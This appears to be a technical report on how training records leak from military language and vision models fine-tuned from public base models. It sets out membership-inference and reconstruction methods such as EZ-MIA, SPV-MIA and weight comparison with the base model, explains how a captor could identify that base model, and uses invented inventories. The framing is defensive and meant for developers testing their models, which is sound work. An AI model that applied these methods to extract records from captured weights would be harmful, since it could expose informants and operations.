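# Fine-tuning data leakage in military models built on public base models

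## Base models, fine-tuning and the traces that training leaves

Fine-tuning data leakage is the exposure of training records through the finished model. A language model is a file of numbers, and training it further on a specialised set of documents changes those numbers in ways that depend on the documents. Someone who has the file may be able to work out which documents the developer used, or recover parts of them. This matters to armed forces because they often start from a model that anyone can download, then take the fine-tuned version to places where an enemy can capture it.

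One such model is EdgeRunner 20B, which FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues describe in *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025). They trained gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released to the public, on 1.6 million question-and-answer records made from military documentation and websites. The resulting model runs on devices with no network connection. Suppose a unit loses a laptop holding a later model, built in the same way but trained on classified patrol reports. Whoever captures it can copy the model file and download gpt-oss-20b for free. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the download is 12.8 gibibytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. The captor then has the model from before and after the military training, and can run both versions on ordinary hardware.

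### Weights, tokens and loss

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, or parameters, and gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion of them. To use the model, a computer combines the weights with input text through a long series of multiplications and additions to predict what comes next. Whatever remains of a training record is in the values of the weights, because the file contains no list of training documents or searchable database.

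A language model predicts tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rare word or a punctuation mark. The gpt-oss models have a fixed vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Given the text so far, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probabilities add up to 1. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

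Loss measures how badly the prediction turned out. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. A correct prediction made with complete certainty has a loss of zero. For a record x made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss is the average over its tokens:

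L(x) = −[log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] / (n − 1)

Here p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is the probability of the third token given the first two. A low loss means that the model predicts the text well, but not necessarily that the text was in its training data. A stock phrase has a low loss under almost any model trained on English.

### Pretraining, full fine-tuning and LoRA

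Pretraining is the long first stage of training. Developers run enormous amounts of text, most of it from the web, through the model and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to lower the loss. OpenAI used trillions of tokens for the gpt-oss models. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, took 2.1 million hours of processor time on NVIDIA H100 chips, and gpt-oss-20b took over 200,000. Needing this much computing time gives a military supplier a strong reason to start from somebody else's model. OpenAI then trained both models further to reason and use software tools before publishing them. In this report, "base model" means the model as published, including that further training, although many papers use the term only for a model that has just finished pretraining.

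Fine-tuning continues training the base model on a smaller, specialised dataset. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. The weights form large tables, or matrices. Full fine-tuning replaces each matrix W in the base model with W + ΔW, where ΔW is a matrix of changes with the same dimensions as W.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains far fewer numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W and training two thin matrices whose product serves as the change:

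W' = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses r, the rank, and keeps it small. (The product is written AB here, as in *LoRA-Leak* by Ran, He and colleagues (2025); Hu and colleagues write it as BA.) If W has 2,880 rows and 2,880 columns and r is 16, full fine-tuning can change all 8,294,400 numbers in W, while LoRA trains 92,160, about 1.1% as many. Either A or B starts as all zeros, so AB is zero at first and training begins from exactly the base model.

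A developer can ship A and B as a small separate file, or add AB to W and ship only the merged matrix, W'. A captor who has W can still recover AB by subtracting W from W'. Compression can make the subtraction less exact. FitzGerald and colleagues, for instance, rounded their weights to about four bits per number after training, so subtracting the base from their model would give the effect of the training mixed with rounding error.

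### Why a training step lowers the loss on its own records

Training repeats one small operation many times. For a single record x, and with θ standing for all the weights together, the operation is:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(x; θ_old)

The symbol ∇L is the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives how fast the loss on x would rise if that weight increased. The step moves each weight the opposite way. The learning rate η is a small constant that sets the size of the move. When η is small enough, the loss afterwards is approximately

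L(x; θ_new) ≈ L(x; θ_old) − η ‖∇L(x; θ_old)‖²

The last term is a positive number times a square, so the loss on x falls unless the gradient is zero. The leak arises because training lowers the loss on particular records. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason that records with lower loss are on average more likely to have been in the training data.

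In practice, each training step uses the summed gradients of a batch of records. The guarantee then applies to the batch's total loss, so the loss on a single record can rise. Later steps on other records can also undo part of the effect.

Suppose a patrol report contains the sentence "The convoy leaves Checkpoint Amber at 0540", and "0540" is one token for simplicity. Before fine-tuning, the model might give "0540" a probability of 0.001 at that point, which is a loss of 6.9. After fine-tuning, the probability might be 0.2, a loss of 1.6. (Both probabilities are invented.) The model may have learned something about this report in particular, or only a general pattern, such as that convoy reports give times in four digits. In the second case, it would also predict times better in reports outside the training data.

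Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, call the first kind of change unintended memorisation and the second generalisation. They measure memorisation as the number of bits by which the trained model shortens the best available encoding of a record, compared with a reference model that represents general knowledge of such text. With the base model as the reference, the invented figures give log₂(0.2 / 0.001), or about 7.6 bits for the departure time. This probably overstates memorisation, because a public base model may have been trained on few military reports, and some of the 7.6 bits would then reflect ordinary learning about how such reports read. For real text, Morris and colleagues used as their reference a larger model trained on a much wider dataset that included the training data.

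### Why small, repeated datasets leave stronger traces

Pretraining on web-scale text leaves faint traces of most individual documents. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should study how models change during training, attributes this to massive datasets and barely more than one pass over the text. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) contrast this with fine-tuning, which uses far smaller datasets and often several passes over them.

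*FictionalQA* (2025) describes the link between repeated training samples and extractable memorisation as the most widely corroborated result in the field. The effect can be strong on small datasets. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), sixteen passes over the data produced near-perfect memorisation with both 200 and 3,200 examples, and loss approached zero on the training examples while rising on unseen ones.

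Military developers also have a reason to repeat their data. FitzGerald and colleagues found that five to ten passes gave the best balance between military performance and general ability, although they used one pass for most of their runs to save computing time. They also found that very low learning rates worked best, and these reduce memorisation, so the number of passes alone does not show how much a given model has memorised. It also does not account for repetition within the data. If forty patrol reports mention the same checkpoint and training makes five passes, the name comes up two hundred times. A pipeline like theirs, which turns each document into several questions and answers, can also repeat a fact in different words.

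The size of the dataset also affects memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models on the same text with and without inserted passages, varying the number of copies and the size of the surrounding corpus. Memorisation depended on how frequent a passage was relative to the whole corpus, so a password that appears once is memorised better in a small corpus than in a large one. They also found that models can forget sensitive text that appears early in training and does not recur. These experiments concern pretraining, and memorisation may develop differently during fine-tuning. Still, both findings suggest that a military model is more likely to retain its sensitive records, because they make up a small dataset and come last in training.

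Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, which comes to about 9 gigabytes for a model with 20.9 billion weights. This figure is rough because they studied models of at most 1.5 billion weights. Trillions of tokens of pretraining text take up terabytes, while a fine-tuning set of 1.6 million records at 1,000 characters each takes up 1.6 gigabytes. The weights already carry the results of pretraining, so the 9 gigabytes are not free space for military data. The comparison shows only that limited capacity does not protect a small dataset from being memorized in the way that it protects most web text.

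### Membership inference and reconstruction

A captor can try to find out whether a given record was in the fine-tuning data, which is called membership inference. The captor must already have the record or a close copy, perhaps from an intercepted message or a seized document. Anyone holding the weights can compute the record's token probabilities, and the captor uses these to give the record a score. A score above a chosen cut-off counts as evidence of membership. Text that was certainly not used in training helps to set the cut-off.

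A membership test gives only a yes or no answer on whether a document was in the fine-tuning data, but that can be useful to someone who captures the model. If the test is positive for one of the captor's own supply plans, the captor learns that the other side has a copy. A positive result can also confirm that a document of doubtful origin is genuine.

Reconstruction means recovering training records, or close approximations, without already having them. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "data reconstruction" for recovering sensitive training data from aggregate information and "training data extraction" for getting a generative model to output its training data in response to prompts. Here, "reconstruction" covers both, because a captor with the weights can attempt either. The captor needs a way to generate candidate text from the model, and any fragment they already hold is useful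 because it can be used in a prompt. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more memorised text when the prompt is longer, the model is larger or the training data contained more copies of the text.

The captor then has to separate recovered text from plausible invention, which is difficult with military writing because much of it follows fixed formats. *Position* notes that apparent memorisation after a single exposure is often the model filling in a template. A patrol report in the correct format, with a believable time and place, may not correspond to any actual report. The captor can check such candidates with membership inference, which NIST describes as a building block for extraction.

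### Measuring how well a test works

To measure membership inference, the developer needs records that were in the fine-tuning data (members) and similar records that were not (non-members). The test scores each record, and a higher score means the record is judged more likely to be a member. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The developer can also set the cut-off score so that the test wrongly flags only a chosen share of non-members, such as 1%. The share of members the test detects at that cut-off is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

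The two measures can disagree. The table applies two invented tests to four members and four non-members.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the members | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 7, 6, 5, 2 |
| Scores of the non-members | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 8, 4, 3, 1 |
| Pairs in which the member scores higher | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| AUC | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Members detected with no false alarms | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
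| Members detected with one false alarm (a 25% false-positive rate) | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Test A and Test B have the same AUC, but a captor who can act only on near-certain results would learn something from Test A and nothing from Test B. Carlini and colleagues make the same argument using an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is only about 0.51, yet the people it identifies have lost their privacy completely. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at very low false-positive rates, 0.1% or less.

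Low false-positive rates matter even more when few of the captor's candidate records are members. Suppose the captor has 10,000 candidate documents, of which 100 were in the fine-tuning data, and a test that detects 40% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The test will flag 40 members and 99 non-members, so fewer than a third of the flagged documents are members.

### What the public base model adds

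All of this would also apply, to some degree, to a model trained wholly in secret. But its captor would hold only the finished weights, and could not easily tell whether a record had a low loss because it was used in training or because any model would predict it well. The captor could compare the model with a public one, but the two would differ in their pretraining data and often in their vocabulary, and subtracting the public model's weights would show nothing useful about the military training. When the military model is built on a public base model, much of this difficulty disappears because the captor can obtain the weights from before fine-tuning. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary who holds both the original and the fine-tuned weights, and Ilić and colleagues point out that comparing the two models' probabilities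 directly measures what fine-tuning changed. In the convoy example, a probability of 0.2 for "0540" means little until the captor sees that the public model gave it 0.001. The captor can also subtract one set of weights from the other and study the difference without having a candidate record. The captor is unlikely to have trouble finding the right base model, since LoRA files work only with the model they were trained on, and Ran and colleagues note that the information accompanying these files typically names it.

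## List what an enemy would hold after a capture

Before running any leakage test, the developer should list what a captor would have in hand, because the list determines which tests are worth running. A captor with readable weights and the right base model can start comparing the two at once. A captor with an encrypted weights file and no key cannot, but may still be able to open the folder of maps beside it. The inventory needs entries for:

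- the device, and its likely state when lost (switched off, locked, or running with a user logged in)
- the weights, and whether the captor could read them
- the base model, including the exact release, and how a captor would find out which one it was
- every other file on the device, such as documents, maps, logs and settings
- records that the enemy may already have through theft, interception, capture or publication.

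Each place that holds a copy of the model needs its own inventory. A laptop in a vehicle and a supplier's server may contain the same weights, but the server may also contain the training data. A thief who found that data would not need to extract it from the model.

### What investigators read from the Zaporizhzhia drones

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing three people. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Ukrainian investigators found no antennas in the wreckage or on other drones that struck the city. Each drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Operators had sent the Molniya towards the petrol station, and its software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

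The module from the attack had no encryption. Investigators could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and read code that showed which types of target it would recognise and attack. Modules from intact test drones had no encryption either, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

These reports give enough detail to list the device and the other files in an inventory, but not the base model. They do not name the neural network or say whether its developers started from public weights. They also do not mention anyone extracting the weights, which were almost certainly on the module because a drone with no antenna has to recognise its target by itself. Vadym Kushnikov, an expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone was "trained in virtual reality". If that means the training images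 were simulated, recovering one would reveal little to Ukraine about what Russian reconnaissance had photographed.

Reports on other captured weapons also do little more than identify the hardware. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists the same minicomputer in V2U drones, in a camera-equipped version of the Shahed-136 and in the S-71M missile. For the missile, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that the hardware may indicate the use of AI.

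A brief search found no public report of anyone comparing the model from a captured weapon with a public base model. An intelligence service that had made such a comparison would have little reason to publish it. The Zaporizhzhia case does show that captors can reach the files.

### Military language models with public bases

More is known about language models, because their suppliers advertise them. The best documented is EdgeRunner 20B, which FitzGerald and colleagues built from gpt-oss-20b. Its training data consists of 1.6 million records generated from military documents, not the documents themselves. One language model summarised each document, a second wrote questions and answers from sections of it, and a third graded the results, correcting some and discarding others. Training passed over these records ten times.

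A captor who has a copy of the source manual but not the training record would have to write similar questions and answers from the manual before testing the model. The subject matter appears to be mostly doctrine and reference material, though FitzGerald and colleagues do not give the documents' classification. The software around the model may expose more than the model itself. It lets users select documents for the model to search, and it has logging and export functions, so a lost laptop could contain whole documents in plain text.

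EdgeRunner-Camo probably had more sensitive training data. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reports that the company fine-tuned this model on Army data, including data from CamoGPT, the Army's chatbot. To handle controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts but does not classify, the company trained in an environment that met the Defense Department's Impact Level 5 security requirements. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) reports that CamoGPT draws on internal doctrine and training materials and has protections for controlled unclassified information and some classified information. Tradewind AI lists a separate version on SIPR, a US network for secret material.

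Nothing in the announcement suggests that secret material went into EdgeRunner-Camo. But "data from CamoGPT" could mean the documents behind the chatbot or the questions soldiers typed into it, and those questions would show what units were working on. The announcement also does not name the base model. It calls EdgeRunner-Camo open-weight but describes its use only on the company's platform and on systems open to national security partners. If the company published the weights, an enemy could get them without capturing anything.

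Defense Llama runs on better-protected networks and appears to have been trained on less sensitive text. Scale AI fine-tuned it from Meta's Llama 3 and offers it through the company's Donovan platform on classified networks. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, the training data combined military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon-aligned policy. Scale AI also wrote many examples that followed the intelligence community's style guides, and trained the model to stop refusing questions about warfare. Much of this material is public or nearly so. An enemy who captured the system would probably learn more from users' prompts than from the training data.

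None of these descriptions includes patrol reports, intelligence reports or other records of operations, but that may change. In Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, an investor describes start-ups that fine-tune open-source models for classified settings and for use at the front. Smack Technologies, a company in the article, is training models on military intelligence and operators' experience, though it is unclear from the article whether it starts from a public model.

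### Vision models in weapons

There is no equally clear example of a vision model. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that Ukrainian engineers increasingly build on existing computer-vision models and open-source software. They train small models on small datasets taken from a company's own battlefield operations, from social media, or from defence ministry data that companies may use only in a protected environment. They also encrypt the onboard software.

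A model is more likely to memorise a small dataset, so this practice should worry a developer most. But CSIS describes an industry and does not trace any named weapon to a named set of public weights.

A weapon with a vision model tuned from public weights is a likely case for planning purposes, but it has not yet been documented. A Russian project comes close. In The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), developers of an autonomous drone swarm used captured battlefield footage from Ukraine to train a classifier that sorted targets into friendly and enemy, but the article does not name a base model.

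### How a captor identifies the base model

The supplier has often already announced which base model it used, as with EdgeRunner 20B. If not, the name may be in the files on the device. LoRA files usually include it, and full models often have configuration files that give the architecture and the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens).

If a supplier has removed all such labels, the captor can still use the weights to narrow the search. The number and dimensions of the matrices rule out most public models, and where several candidates have the same dimensions, the captor can compare the values. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this in a storage system, later called ZipLLM. The system saves space by keeping only the differences between a fine-tuned model and its base,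 so it has to find the base when the labels are missing.

They first subtracted Llama-3.1-8B from three models fine-tuned from it. Most of the differences were zero or close to zero. When they subtracted it from three models of the Mistral-7B-v0.3 family, which has almost the same architecture but separate pretraining, the differences were much larger. They then defined a bit distance between two models with n weights each:

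D(w, ŵ) = (1/n) Σ H(wᵢ, ŵᵢ)

H counts the bits that differ between weights in the same position in the two models. With 16-bit weights, the distance D could range from 0 for identical files to 16. In the paper's simulations of fine-tuning, the distance between a model and its base was between 3.5 and 6, while models from different families were more than 6 apart. A cut-off of 4 correctly classified 93.5% of pairs as same-family or not.

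Identifying the family is easier than identifying the exact parent. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are only about 4 bits apart, which is no further than some fine-tuned models are from their own base. This would matter for a model like Defense Llama, where the public description says "Llama 3" without giving the size or the exact release. A captor would do what the storage system does and choose the candidate with the smallest distance. (Comparing against a near relative instead of the exact base can distort later tests.)

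A captor can sometimes identify the base model more quickly by computing a short fingerprint, or hash, of each matrix and looking for the same hash among public base models. This works if fine-tuning left any matrix unchanged, as LoRA does with every matrix it is not attached to, and the supplier has not rounded or converted that matrix. Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned models on the Hugging Face model-sharing site in early 2025, 99.64% of the total, which leaves only about 1,600 base models to check.

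The distances come from a study of language models, so they do not carry over directly to vision models. The same steps should still work, because developers often replace the last layer of a vision model to suit their own target classes but leave the dimensions of the earlier layers unchanged. Unless the supplier trained the base model itself and kept it private, whoever compiles the inventory should assume that a captor will identify it. A developer who doubts this can give the unlabelled weights to a colleague and see how long it takes to identify the base.

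### Records that the enemy already has

The entry for candidate records needs as much care as the one for the weights, because a captor needs these records for membership inference. Theft from suppliers may produce far more of them than seized papers or intercepted messages. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) summarises a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which a Russia-linked group took the contents of email accounts at two or more makers of drone components. The group also stole a software development kit for a drone's computer-vision system, then spent several days working out the product's architecture, components and suppliers. AI agents processed hundreds of gigabytes of the group's stolen data.

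After a theft like that, an enemy could use the emails and attachments in membership tests on any model the company later loses. A study of the product's components could also identify the base model before a weapon is captured.

The enemy can also write candidate sentences to score. The previous section used the example "The convoy leaves Checkpoint Amber at 0540". An enemy who knows the wording and the checkpoint, and assumes that convoys leave on a five-minute mark, has only 288 possible times to score. A blank report form can reveal the wording, so it belongs in the inventory even if it is not secret.

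### What each kind of leak would tell an enemy

A positive membership test on a document is usually most damaging when the document is the enemy's own, such as an operations order. The enemy then knows that the other side had a copy before training ended, and can change the plan and start looking for the source of the leak. The test does not show how the document got out or who read it. A negative result is much less useful, because a developer may hold thousands of documents that never went into the training data.

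For an image, a positive test means that the developer obtained the image and used it. The enemy needs the same frame or a near copy, which is harder to get than a document, because the enemy's own photograph of a tank won't match the one a drone took. Suppose the enemy recovers the memory card from a crashed reconnaissance drone and finds footage of its own concealed fuel depot. It then knows that the drone filmed the depot, but not whether the drone sent the footage back before crashing. From a positive test, the enemy would learn that the footage was sent, and it would move the fuel. If the frame came from social media instead, the same result would be of almost no use.

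The enemy can use reconstruction to obtain information it did not already have, such as an informant's name or a frame from a hidden camera. The harm depends partly on how long the information stays useful. A convoy's departure time last spring may be useless by autumn, while an informant's name can be dangerous for decades. The model may have invented some of the recovered reports, but a captor does not need all of them to be accurate. If ten reports put convoys at the same checkpoint shortly before six in the morning, the routine may be real even if two of the reports are invented.

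The inventory should therefore record, for each kind of leak, the worst thing an enemy could learn and how long it would matter.

### Inventories for two invented systems

The laptop assistant answers questions for patrol units. The drone classifier picks out military vehicles for a strike drone. Both systems and all the figures in the table are invented.

| | Laptop assistant | Drone classifier |
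|---|---|---|
| Device | A laptop in a patrol vehicle, possibly captured while running and logged in | A small commercial computer in a single-use drone; some drones will land intact |
| Fine-tuning data | 12,000 classified patrol reports in their original wording, five passes | 6,000 labelled frames, thirty passes: 4,500 from reconnaissance drones, 1,500 from social media |
| Weights | gpt-oss-20b and a separate LoRA file; encrypted on disk, readable while a user is logged in | One file, fully fine-tuned, not encrypted |
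| Base model | Named in the LoRA file's settings | Not named; a public detection model that a captor could find from its layer dimensions and weights |
| Other files | A search library of 300 of the patrol reports; chat logs; user names | Terrain images of the route; a list of eight target classes; mission settings |
| Records the enemy may have | Two reports from a seized vehicle; a blank report form; its own supply plan, which one patrol report quotes | Footage from one crashed reconnaissance drone; the 1,500 public frames |
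| Worst result of a membership test | The enemy learns that its supply plan leaked; matters until the plan changes | The enemy learns that footage of its fuel depot was sent back; matters until the fuel moves |
| Worst result of reconstruction | Names of local informants; matters for decades | A frame that gives away a hidden camera; matters while the camera is in use |

A captor who opens the laptop's search library can read its 300 reports whether or not the model has memorised them, so leakage tests on the assistant should use the other 11,700. The terrain images and class list stored with the drone's classifier would reveal the route and the intended targets, much as they did in Zaporizhzhia. Testing the classifier's weights for leakage is still worthwhile for the 4,500 reconnaissance frames, which are not stored anywhere else on the drone.

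## Test whether known records can be recognised

A developer can run the captor's membership test before fielding the model. The result will be clearer than anything a captor could get, because the developer knows which records went into training. The test has five steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, pick records at random from the available pool and hold them back.
2. Fine-tune the base model on the rest.
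3. Score the held-back records (the non-members) and a random sample of the training records (the members), running each record through both the base model and the fine-tuned model.
4. Find the cut-off score that only 1% of the non-members exceed.
5. Count the share of members above that cut-off, then repeat the last two steps for 0.1%.

The invented laptop assistant from the inventory trained on 12,000 patrol reports. Suppose its developer started with 14,000 and held back 2,000. Twenty of the held-back reports would pass the 1% cut-off, and two would pass the 0.1% cut-off. The developer scores 2,000 training reports, leaving out the 300 that the laptop stores in plain text anyway. If 640 of the 2,000 pass the 1% cut-off, the detection rate is 32%. Someone should then read those 640 reports, because even a low rate is serious if the recognisable reports name informants.

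### Choosing the records to hold back

The held-back records must resemble the training records in everything except whether the model was trained on them. If all the training reports date from spring and all the held-back ones from June, a test can separate them by the dates in the text and appear to detect memorisation. Ilić and colleagues note that such differences often explain why tests appear to succeed on pretraining data.

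*CheckMIABench* (2026) first trained classifiers to separate members from non-members by their text alone, without using the language model. The classifiers did no better than guessing, so the split was sound. On that split of pretraining text, no membership test achieved an AUC significantly above 0.5 against models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A military developer can run the same check with any standard text classifier. If the classifier can tell the two groups apart, the developer should fix the split before testing the model.

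Random selection can also go wrong when several records describe the same event. If two soldiers report on one patrol and only one report goes into training, the other counts as a non-member even though some of its content was in the training data. It may score high and push up the cut-off, which makes the model look safer than it is. The developer should therefore hold back all the reports from a patrol together. For the drone classifier, the developer should hold back whole flights, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical.

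The number of records held back from training limits how strict the test can be. Jun and No (2026) warn in *JUMP* that, with 1,000 such records, their results at a 0.1% false-positive rate depend on roughly one false positive. In one of their experiments, detection fell from 36% at a 1% false-positive rate to 1% at a 0.1% rate. A developer who can hold back only a few hundred records should report the result at the 1% rate, give the counts behind it, and treat any stricter result as a rough indication.

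A captor has to set the cut-off without these records. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) describes a test that sets the cut-off on general text and accepts about 10% false positives. Against a military model, that cut-off would probably flag far too many patrol reports, because fine-tuning makes all such reports easier to predict, including those the model was not trained on. A more careful captor could fill in a captured blank form with invented patrols and set the cut-off on those.

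### Why loss alone is a weak test

The simplest score is the record's loss under the fine-tuned model. A low loss counts as evidence that the record was in the fine-tuning data. This score can be computed without the base model, but stock phrases have a low loss under almost any model. A loss cut-off therefore flags routine text, such as "Nothing significant to report, weather clear", and can miss a report full of unusual place names, which is usually the kind worth protecting.

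In the experiments by Ilić and colleagues, the loss-only test detected between 1.6% and 5.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, where guessing would detect 1%. A developer who ran only this test could conclude that a leaking model was safe.

### Comparing the loss with the base model's loss

The base model shows how predictable a record was before fine-tuning. Subtracting the fine-tuned model's loss from the base model's loss gives a score for how much the training helped:

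s(x) = L_base(x) − L_ft(x)

*Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) credits Mireshghallah and colleagues with proposing a likelihood-ratio test that uses the original model as the reference. The link to likelihood ratios follows from the definition of loss. Each loss is an average of negative log probabilities over the n − 1 predicted tokens, so the difference is

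s(x) = [1 / (n − 1)] × Σ [log p_ft(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log p_base(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

where the sum runs from t = 2 to n. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. Writing P(x) for the product of all the token probabilities in the record gives

s(x) = [1 / (n − 1)] × log [P_ft(x) / P_base(x)]

The score is the log-likelihood ratio of the two models, divided by the number of predicted tokens so that records do not score higher just because they are long. The table shows this score for two invented records.

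| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under the base model | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Loss under the fine-tuned model | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Base loss minus fine-tuned loss | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Rank by fine-tuned loss alone | 1 | 2 |
| Rank by the comparison | 2 | 1 |

Comparing each record's loss before and after the military training makes B the more likely member. The training raised the typical probability of B's tokens by a factor of about 3.7 (e^1.3 ≈ 3.67), but raised that of A's tokens by only about 11% (e^0.1 ≈ 1.11). If the records were ranked only by their loss after training, A would come first, because 2.0 is lower than 2.6.

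A score of 1.3 also reflects what the model learned about patrol reports in general, so it does not prove that B was in the training data. B counts as detected if the 1% cut-off among held-back reports is 1.1, but if the cut-off is 1.4, B looks like a report that the model learned to predict from similar ones.

The plain comparison improves AUC more than it improves detection at strict cut-offs. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, Ilić and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.65 for loss alone. Average detection at 1% rose only from 2.5% to 5.1%.

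### EZ-MIA looks only at the model's errors

The plain comparison weights every token equally, although many tokens reveal little about membership. If every report mentions Checkpoint Amber, for example, both models will predict "Amber" after "Checkpoint". The EZ-MIA ("error zone") test by Ilić and colleagues ignores such tokens and uses only error positions, where the fine-tuned model's most probable next token differs from the actual next token.

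Suppose the fine-tuned model is given "The convoy leaves Checkpoint Amber at" and assigns a probability of 0.3 to "0600" and 0.2 to "0540", the correct time. This is an error position because the model's top prediction is wrong. But the base model gave "0540" a probability of only 0.001, so fine-tuning raised it 200-fold without making it the top prediction.

At each error position, the test computes the shift in log probability:

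δₜ = log p_ft(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log p_base(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

It then adds up the upward shifts to get P and the sizes of the downward shifts to get N. The score is P/N.

A record might have five error positions, with log probability shifts of +0.8, +0.5, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.2. P is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.6, N is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the score is 1.6 / 0.4 = 4, meaning the upward shifts total four times the downward shifts.

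Dividing P by N cancels out the size of the shifts. If another record had shifts ten times as large in the same pattern, its total shift would be 12 instead of 1.2, but its score would still be 4. This helps because rare words make probabilities vary widely whether or not the record was in training. The test classifies a record as a member if it has no downward shifts (N = 0) or no errors. Neither case arose among the 2,000 records in a preliminary experiment.

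### Why the signal is strongest at errors

The reason lies in how training adjusts predictions. Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives each token v in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit and written zᵥ here. The gradient of the loss at one position with respect to these logits is

∂Lₜ/∂zᵥ = p(v) − 1 if v is the correct token, and p(v) if it is any other token

Training therefore pushes the correct token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is nearly twenty times as strong when p is 0.02 (1 − p = 0.98) as when p is 0.95 (1 − p = 0.05).

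Only members receive this push directly. A non-member's probabilities also change, but through what the model learned from other records, and those changes can be in either direction. Ilić and colleagues write the shift as δₜ = Mₜ + Gₜ, where M is the effect of training on the record itself and G is the effect of training on all the others. M is zero for a non-member, and they assume it is zero or more for a member. Adding a positive M to any shift must increase P, reduce N or do both.

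The argument is simplified, because training changes weights that all tokens share and cannot set each logit independently, but measurements support the general pattern. The researchers sorted records into five levels of difficulty, and the average shift at error positions was higher for members at every level. It was 0.312 for members and 0.041 for non-members among the easiest records, and 0.279 and 0.005 among the hardest.

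They also counted how often fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. In a GPT-2 model trained on encyclopedia text, this happened at 69% of the positions where the model had predicted the wrong token for members, and 52% for non-members. Where the model had predicted correctly, the figures were 32% and 28%, so the gap was about four times as wide at the errors.

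The choice of positions seems to matter more than dividing P by N. In an experiment with GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, P/N gave an AUC of 0.895 at error positions and 0.797 at positions that the model predicted correctly. The share of error positions with an upward shift gave a slightly higher AUC of 0.904. On this evidence, a developer can use that share instead of P/N.

### SPV-MIA, the main competing test

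In *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) address the same weakness in the plain comparison by building a better reference model. Their method, SPV-MIA, prompts the fine-tuned model with short pieces of text and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the output. This new reference model should pick up the subject and style of the training data without having seen the records themselves.

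The test also changes what it measures. It makes slightly reworded versions of the candidate record in pairs, usually by masking 20% of the tokens and having another model fill them in. A memorised record should be noticeably more probable than its near neighbours. With N pairs of reworded versions, x⁺ and x⁻, the drop in probability is

V(x) = p(x) − (1 / 2N) × Σ [p(xᵢ⁺) + p(xᵢ⁻)]

and the final score is V under the fine-tuned model minus V under the new reference model. (The original formula has the opposite sign; here a higher score means a likelier member.) This takes about 42 runs of a model per record, plus the extra fine-tuning. EZ-MIA takes two runs and no training.

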